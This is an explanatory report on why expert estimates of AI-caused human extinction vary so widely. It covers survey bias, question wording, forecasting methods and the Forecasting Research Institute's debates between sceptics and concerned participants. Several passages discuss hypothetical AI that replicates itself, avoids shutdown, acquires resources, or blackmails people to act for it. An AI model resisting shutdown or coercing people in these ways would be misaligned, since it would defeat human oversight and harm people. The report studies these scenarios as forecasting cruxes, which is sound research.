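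This is a good defence of the median, which depends only on how many people are on each side of it. From a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that something like 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks the true figure is probably lower. In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not respond, so this group would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents hold much the same views as the people who replied, the median for everyone contacted would be the survey's 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the survey's median.

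The same refusals would matter much more at the bottom of the range. If one respondent in twenty gave a risk close to zero, including the refusers would raise that share from 5% to about 13%. Non-response could also inflate the top of the range. Suppose 5% of all researchers put the risk at 25% or more, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to take part. They would make up 9.5% of respondents, close to the one in ten in the actual survey. The median would hardly change, but the most worried group would look almost twice its real size. Non-response could therefore distort the survey's shares at both extremes even if Grace's median is accurate.

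Respondents who had thought more about the subject had a higher median estimate. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about AI because they were already worried, so the difference may not mean that studying the subject makes people more worried.

### Motives on both sides

People on each side also suspect that the other side's interests shape its estimates. Critics of the AI Impacts survey note that Open Philanthropy, a supporter of effective altruism, funded it. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias while trying to introduce it. Van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Safety researchers' grants, salaries and status also depend partly on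 others believing that the danger is real.

Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could bias AI researchers' estimates downwards. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, and may leave, as Coxon did. Those who stay have salaries, and sometimes company shares, that would be hard to justify if their estimates were high. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

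Financial interest alone predicts the answers poorly, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median. Selection by career is harder to rule out, because the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers would look the same whether selection made the first group too worried, the second too relaxed, or both. A better test would record students' estimates before they choose a field, then ask them again several years later.

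## The view that the way of asking shapes the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, also asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When it asked people from the same sample in a different way, the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The estimates of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of only about eight. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore arise when people turn a vague belief into a number.

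### Percentages and "1 in X"

The first survey asked for percentages, and the graduates put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5%. In the follow-up, the researchers first showed people ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring. titotal suggests that seeing very small probabilities may pull answers down, but that asking for percentages may also pull them up, since nearly all the percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 100.

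Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Respondents seem to have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, although both medians had fallen by a factor of more than half a million.

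The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the answer format and the examples changed together. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Separate evidence that the format matters comes from *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which reports that people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than one of "5%". If so, someone expressing a given level of worry would choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X" than as a percentage. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* similarly said that a 0.1% risk of extinction sounds low, while 1 in 1,000 sounds high.

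The closest thing to a test of the two causes is an older paper unrelated to AI, *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015), which reports three experiments on unlikely hazards. Whether people answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000" strongly affected the size of their estimates, and showing them the probabilities of other risks did not shrink that effect. Seeing those probabilities did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but it changed estimates for more common events less. Both the format and the examples therefore probably contributed to the drop in the extinction survey, but nobody knows how much each did. Commenters on the institute's announcement suggested two further versions that would help, one with the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and one that used "1 in X" but gave only common events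 as examples.

Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, while the actual chance is about 1 in 50,000.

In another follow-up, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people gave the lowest number that was left. Karger wasn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or were using the number to mean "very unlikely". If they meant "very unlikely", their answers are little help in telling whether they would put the risk at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

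### Would experts change their answers as much?

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still lower an estimate by a factor of about 600.

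In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace considers whether the researchers in her survey could have said 5% when they meant a tiny probability. She thinks this is unlikely, because someone whose real guess was one in a million but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. She also asks whether, if 5% stands for less than 1%, 10% stands for less than 2%, and what 50% would stand for. It would be odd if many researchers really meant numbers above 10% and hardly any meant numbers around 5%.

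This is a convincing reply to the idea that people round tiny numbers up to 5%, but it assumes they have a number in mind before they see the question. The graduates' answers suggest that many people don't. Their median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million.

Grace also argues that people who think about a subject for years will come across examples of rare events. If such examples reliably lowered estimates, the researchers who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest ones, but their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This is weaker evidence, because reading about AI does not teach people the odds of unrelated rare events, such as being struck by lightning. She adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable than the higher ones.

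The superforecasters' estimates give her position some support. They were used to probabilities and could enter tiny ones, yet their median of 0.38% was more than 100,000 times the graduates' second answer.

However large the effect is among experts, it can't explain their disagreement if it moves everyone equally. All the respondents to one survey see the same format, so a change of format that divided everyone's odds by 1,000 would leave them as far apart in log-odds as before. But if the effect moved only people without a settled view, asking for percentages could hide most of the disagreement. Suppose that ten researchers in a hundred would answer 50% in any format, while the other 90 would answer 3% in percentages and 1 in 10 million in the other format. Switching from percentages to the other format would lower the mean only from 7.7% to 5%, but it would raise the ratio between the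 two groups' answers from about 17 to five million.

Some people may also use bigger numbers than others for anything unlikely. The institute found that tournament participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. That pattern could come from how they use numbers, but Karger thinks it could also reflect a belief about how fragile the world is, which would be a real disagreement. Asking the same participants about lightning deaths, or other rare events with known frequencies, would help distinguish the two explanations.

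### Small changes in the question

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. About half received the simplest wording, and about a quarter received each of the others.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
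| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the outcome, so answers to the third question should have been no higher than answers to the first, but they were the highest of all. The difference between the two means is about three times its standard error, assuming that answers to both questions were equally spread out, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Support theory predicts a result like this, because naming a cause brings a particular story to mind. The wording moved answers up from the low end towards the middle. The 100-year deadline lowered answers slightly, as it should.

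The survey's five-way question, which asked people to divide 100% among outcomes, pulls answers away from both extremes. Someone almost sure of disaster, for example, has to look at four alternatives while entering zeros for them. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the simplest extinction question, although the medians were the same. One would expect the five-way answers to be higher, because that question told people to assume that machines would surpass human workers, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Nearly everyone answered one question of each type, so the difference did not come from asking different people.

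Some respondents with no opinion may also have split the 100% evenly, giving 20% to each outcome. But at most about 28% of all respondents can have done this, because 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or higher and about 10% gave it 25% or higher.

Logically equivalent questions can get different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others for its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats ask for points on the same probability curve, but the choice of format affected the answers to every prediction question, so the researchers averaged the two. The questions were about when AI would gain certain abilities, so the result does not show which way a similar change would move estimates of catastrophe.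 But anyone who estimates the risk by 2100 has to guess when powerful AI will arrive, and that guess could also depend on the format.

### Round numbers, zeros and fifty-fifty

People who round to whole percentages turn very small probabilities into either 1% or 0%. Rounding can't explain all the zeros, because forecasters in the persuasion tournament could enter tiny fractions and some still answered zero. Grilo counted 31 answers of exactly zero across four extinction questions, and superforecasters gave 25 of them.

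Another habit pushes answers towards the middle. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that some people write 50% to mean "I don't know". A few such answers can noticeably raise a mean. If one in ten of those who answered AI Impacts' simplest extinction question did this, the mean for the rest would be about 12%, compared with 16.2% for everyone. Their median would still be 5%, which is the whole group's 45th percentile.

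Mistakes near the ends of the scale have a similar effect. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones and avoid answers near 0% or 100%. This is partly because someone whose considered view is 0.1% can err by at most 0.1 percentage points downward but by up to 99.9 upward. If everyone in a group believes 0.1% but one in 50 carelessly answers 50%, the group's mean answer is about 1.1%, eleven times what its members believe.

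titotal compares estimating a small probability with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people know that the population is more than 10,000 and less than a billion or so, which limits their error to about five orders of magnitude. Nothing similar limits how small a probability can be, so an estimate on a log-odds scale can be too low by any amount. Careless answers can therefore pull a group's mean towards the middle in percentages while spreading its members further apart in log-odds.

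Modesty can raise estimates too. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything here, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. titotal calls this "humility bias", which would produce round, modest-sounding answers like the 5% that was common in the AI Impacts survey.

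It is harder to say whether people make Ed's mistake about AI. Geologists can show that Ed is wrong from the record of past eruptions, but no such record exists for machines more capable than humans. A very low estimate would need other support, such as a good argument that these machines would have no reason to harm us. People who find no such argument convincing may be right to avoid estimates as low as one in a million.

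### Predicting what other people will say

The Forecasting Research Institute started an expert panel in 2025 and asked it a question whose answers were easy to misread. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025.

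The probability of a scenario and its expected share of the vote would be the same if everyone could agree in 2030 on which scenario had happened. Disagreement among the voters pulls predictions of the vote towards the middle. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance might expect 80% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. They should then predict an average vote of 13.5%. With the same expectations, someone who gives rapid progress a 95% chance should predict 76.5%. The question was about the speed of progress, so confusing the two numbers did not affect any estimate of catastrophe, but it could still have misled people who use the speed of progress to judge the risk.

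Asking people to predict one another's answers can be useful when the organisers are clear about what the answers mean. Karger described an experiment in which three groups of 500 members of the public answered short-run questions that researchers could later score. One group gave its opinions unpaid, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. He warned that it matters whom people are predicting, because somebody paid to guess a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject might just say 50%.

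The tournament collected predictions of this sort as well, but its published medians for extinction are mainly people's own unpaid opinions.

### Do the numbers measure enough to guide anyone?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing in their 2024 essay on existential risk probabilities that these numbers are too unreliable to inform policy, no matter how carefully anyone collects them. A probability can rest on the frequency of similar events, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does, or on a theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction from AI has neither a suitable set of past events nor a good enough theory, which leaves only personal judgement.

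People who judge the risk from past events can choose different events. One might compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Another might compare it with the arrival of humans among other large animals, which was followed by many extinctions. The historical record doesn't show which comparison is right.

Even abundant data may not help much. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism over 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends the trend over another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times smaller. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism,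 and those deaths involve current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Personal judgement would be easier to trust if the people making it had good records on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success with ordinary forecasts carries over to very unlikely events, and the scoring of forecasting tournaments supports their doubt. Under the Brier score, which tournaments often use, someone could win for years while being very bad at estimating small probabilities. The score penalises people by the square of the gap between their forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). If an event's true probability is *q*, someone who forecasts *p* gets an average penalty (*p* − *q*)² higher than if they had forecast *q*. A person who gives 60% to events that happen half the time is penalised an extra 0.01 per question on average. A person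 who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance is penalised only an extra 0.0001, although their estimate is 10,000 times too high.

Testing small probabilities directly takes many questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is fairly good evidence that their estimates are too high, since this would happen only 5% of the time if they were right. The same test of a one-in-a-million forecast would need about three million events. The tournament's results so far also do not show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk.

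Karger is more hopeful. He thinks researchers can ask people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, find out which way of asking produces the most accurate answers, and then use that method for extinction. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods work better than others. He accepts that going from lightning to AI is a big leap, because past lightning deaths are a guide to future ones. He suggests moving in stages, for example by next asking for the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the odds.

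Experts' estimates can be unreliable and still carry information. If they were mostly noise, we would expect the same person to give very different answers on different days. Christiano thought he might say 33% one day and 66% another, which changes the odds by a factor of about four. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, a factor of 11. These shifts are much smaller than the gap between an estimate of 1% and Yampolskiy's 99%, which is a factor of almost 10,000. The people at the two ends seem to hold different and fairly stable beliefs, even if they express them badly as numbers.

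### The optimizer's curse

A more specific criticism is that the estimates err in a predictable direction. In a set of uncertain estimates, the option that looks best, or here the threat that looks worst, tends to have been overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. Auction winners often pay too much for the same reason, since the highest bidder has probably overvalued the item. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. If a researcher overestimates the first by a factor of eight, at 2%, and gets the second nearly right, the smaller threat will rank first.

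titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. The researcher's estimate of each one is wrong by a random factor, which is within two orders of magnitude of the truth about 68% of the time. titotal based that error on how widely experts' answers vary. In the typical run, the researcher overestimates the top-ranked threat by a factor of more than 50,000, so that a danger of about one in a million looks like one in a hundred.

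Most of this result comes from the errors. In the simulation, the true probabilities usually span only about two orders of magnitude while the estimates span ten, so the threat at the top is usually one with an enormous error in its favour. It is possible to calculate how large the biggest of the random errors will typically be without running the simulation at all:

| Threats ranked | Typical size of the largest error | titotal's median overestimate |
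|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |
| 100 | 84,000 times | about 100,000 times |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million times | about 1 million times |

titotal gives somewhat different figures for 100 threats in different places, from 50,000 to 100,000.

The curse is worse for poorly understood threats. In another version, titotal made half the threats "grounded", with errors of about one order of magnitude, and left the other half "speculative", with errors of about two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that someone who accepted those figures, but was much less sure of the one for AI, could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

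The simulation assumes much of what it appears to show about serious threats. With titotal's settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%, so anyone who sees an estimate of 5% in that world should assume it is a mistake. titotal chose the 1 in 10 million starting point arbitrarily, and argues that this choice doesn't affect the size of the overestimate. That is true only while the estimates stay well below 100%, because a threat with a true probability of 5% can't be overestimated by more than a factor of 20.

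Readers made related objections in the comments. One thought that the range of true probabilities was far too narrow and the errors probably too large, and that these choices fully explained the result. When titotal tried a wider range and smaller errors, the typical overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100, which would still reduce a 5% estimate to less than 0.05%. titotal also left out correlations between threats, which would probably weaken the curse. titotal thinks the assumed distribution of true probabilities is the most likely flaw in the argument.

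Another reader questioned whether this explanation fits the history of AI risk. Many people became worried about AI because of particular arguments, often before anyone had ranked it against other threats, and some had no connection to the communities that produced the rankings. titotal replies in the article that people are asked for a p(doom) about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because somebody else put AI near the top of a list. Their estimates may then contain the same error because of anchoring or shared assumptions. This is possible, but the argument relies more on how estimates spread between people than on the simulation. Grace's respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%, and they are unlikely to have read a ranking of existential risks.

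If titotal is right, the curse would help explain why people who chose AI as the most important danger give such high numbers, but not why they disagree so much. It also doesn't necessarily mean that they chose the wrong danger. A third reader pointed out that when all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top-ranked threat is still the best guess for the largest one, even though its estimated probability is inflated.

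### Policy already depends on guesses

Grace and Karger both reply that refusing to give probabilities doesn't remove them from decisions. A government that rushes or restricts a technology is already betting on the size of its benefits and harms. Grace would rather hear the guesses of many well-informed people than rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also thinks even rough answers can correct a false belief. People used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was wrong.

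Karger compares the forecasts with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have collected since the 1960s. Written estimates give people a starting point for saying how much more or less worried they are than the experts, and why. The comparison is imperfect because economists can soon check inflation forecasts against actual inflation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, so they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. An explicit number can make such a belief look more scientific than it is. Their argument applies most strongly to burdensome restrictions, and less to measures that would be worth taking for other reasons, such as better computer security.

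A policymaker may also need much less precision than the debate suggests. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If saving a life is worth $10 million, roughly what US regulators assume, the measure is worth its cost as long as the risk is above about 1 in 80,000, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave estimates of 3% and 0.38%, both far above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The difference between the college graduates' two answers does, because the measure would cost about $6,000 per life saved if the risk is 2%, their first answer, and nearly $4 billion if it is 1 in 30 million, their second.

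## Does the gap survive long discussion?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice held long debates over precisely worded questions about AI catastrophe, and neither closed much of the gap between participants' estimates. In 2022, experts and superforecasters argued for four months, and in 2023, a group of 22 people with opposing views worked together for eight weeks. These results suggest that unheard arguments and different readings of vague questions don't fully explain why experts disagree.

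### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later moved into mixed teams, where they had to explain their forecasts to people who disagreed. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts again.

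The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. On long-range questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments with the other side.

After all this, the medians for AI were still far apart:

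| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The median estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all the experts. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI, and Karger once gave them as the AI figures in an interview.

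The ratio between the groups' estimates was almost as large for a global catastrophe as for extinction, so they disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a disaster at all, and less about whether anyone would survive it. They were much closer on how capable AI would become. A few dozen people estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance and experts 85%.

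Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They would find this puzzling among ideal reasoners, because a well-informed person's disagreement is itself evidence. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions so distant that they will never be embarrassed by a wrong answer. They point out that those most concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. That fits their explanation, but someone who expects AI to stay fairly safe until 2030 and become dangerous later would answer the same way.

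Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation: the debate wasn't good enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the months went on.

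### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these critics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group was 11 people whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. To find them, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

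Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than most and excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and fairly prosperous. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they came to think a takeover of some kind was more likely than a catastrophe in this sense.

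The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

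| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In log-odds it fell by 8%, from about 2.5 powers of ten to 2.3.

The debate may have had less effect than the changes in estimates suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments and the public were starting to notice. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. If the concerned group's arguments had persuaded the sceptics, we would expect increases to outnumber decreases by more than one.

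The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, AI had progressed faster than people predicted and companies had incentives to be careless. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and distrusted arguments without real-world examples.

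A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument that survival would need many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The sceptics may therefore have missed an important part of the case, but after a median of 80 hours they were almost certainly familiar with it overall.

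### Scoring a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of another four questions, some of which were more careful versions of the quick ones. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did, and the organisers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

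A crux is valuable to somebody if its answer could change their mind a lot and they aren't already sure what the answer will be. The organisers combined these two requirements in a score called value of information. Their example is Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. These two figures, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, because if Alice expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, her estimate should already be higher.

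So the score can't measure which way she expects to move. It measures how much uncertainty she expects to lose. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is now 0.722. It would be 0.855 at 28% and 0.627 at 15.7%, which gives a weighted average of 0.707. She therefore expects to lose 0.015, or about 2% of what she would lose if a crystal ball told her whether the catastrophe will happen. (The organisers used logarithms in base 10, but the percentage is the same.)

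The best questions for the concerned group as a whole scored about 2%. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each individual, the median score was 5% among the concerned participants and 10% among the sceptics.

For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted had changed their estimates. Concerned participants would learn most from finding out whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, had halved their estimates, and sceptics from finding out whether the tournament's superforecasters had raised their median to at least 5%. The median sceptic would learn nothing from a change in the alignment researchers' estimates. Several popular questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems, had no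 value for the median person in either group.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so the organisers also calculated how much each answer would change the disagreement within every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

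The typical pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. (All the names are aliases.)

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's odds geometrically gives the event a 22% chance. The expected gap afterwards is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the disagreement would shrink by 5.35%, equivalent to about 1.2 points.

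The improvement is small partly because Yael, like Alice, expects her estimate to stay the same on average, and Blake expects the same of his. If they agreed on how likely the event was, the expected gap would stay at exactly 22.7 percentage points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than Yael does, and giving his opinion some weight raises the probability that she will be reassured.

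A question can close a large gap only if two people disagree strongly about what will happen soon but agree on what it would mean for the risk. The organisers imagine one person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't, but the first gives that kind of growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement.

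The real participants had no crux like that. They disagreed about whether the METR event would happen, with the median sceptic giving it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. But if it did happen, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only 1%, and the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and the concerned group lowers its estimate slightly.

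Some answers would probably drive people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Because Claire thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds, the gap between her and Riley would grow by about 10% in expectation.

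The search may have missed better questions, although the organisers also considered cruxes that AI experts had proposed in a separate project at the institute. A small group of mostly superforecasters found that project's questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But 2030 is also early, and what happens by then may reveal little about a danger that might not arrive until 2060.

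### What did narrow the gap

The groups came much closer when the organisers asked about more kinds of harm over a much longer period. At a participant's suggestion, they ran a survey that covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians for at least one of these happening were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
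|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians don't have to add up, so the periods don't sum exactly to the total.)

The size of the gap depended on both the outcome and the deadline. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians differed by a factor of about 200 in odds, or 20 percentage points. For a wider range of harms by the same date, the factor fell to about 6, but the gap in percentage points rose to 27. When the deadline was also extended to 1,000 years, the factor fell to about 1.6 and the gap to 10 points.

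Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were concerned about AI but disagreed strongly about the timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. Several sceptics said they did not find their estimates reassuring, and one of them, Gus, called 1% "a high risk".

Groups with similar totals can still fear different outcomes. The concerned group's median was 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. The sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% compared with 2%, for people misusing AI in a way that caused a large drop in well-being. Nobody knows much about the year 3000, and two people who have no idea what will happen may both choose a number between 30% and 40%. In that case, we learn little about AI from their agreement.

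### Four disagreements about the long run

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to four questions. The first is how long AI will take to surpass people at everything that matters. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

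Sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks might take much longer to automate, as they have for self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought companies would be slow to adopt new systems or might decide not to deploy them. Concerned participants thought that AI as capable as a human researcher would quickly speed up AI research. They also thought it would not need robots, because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

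The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but thought such goals were a small fraction of those an AI might have. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants cited instrumental convergence and added that an AI might kill people as a side effect of using up the land and energy they depend on.

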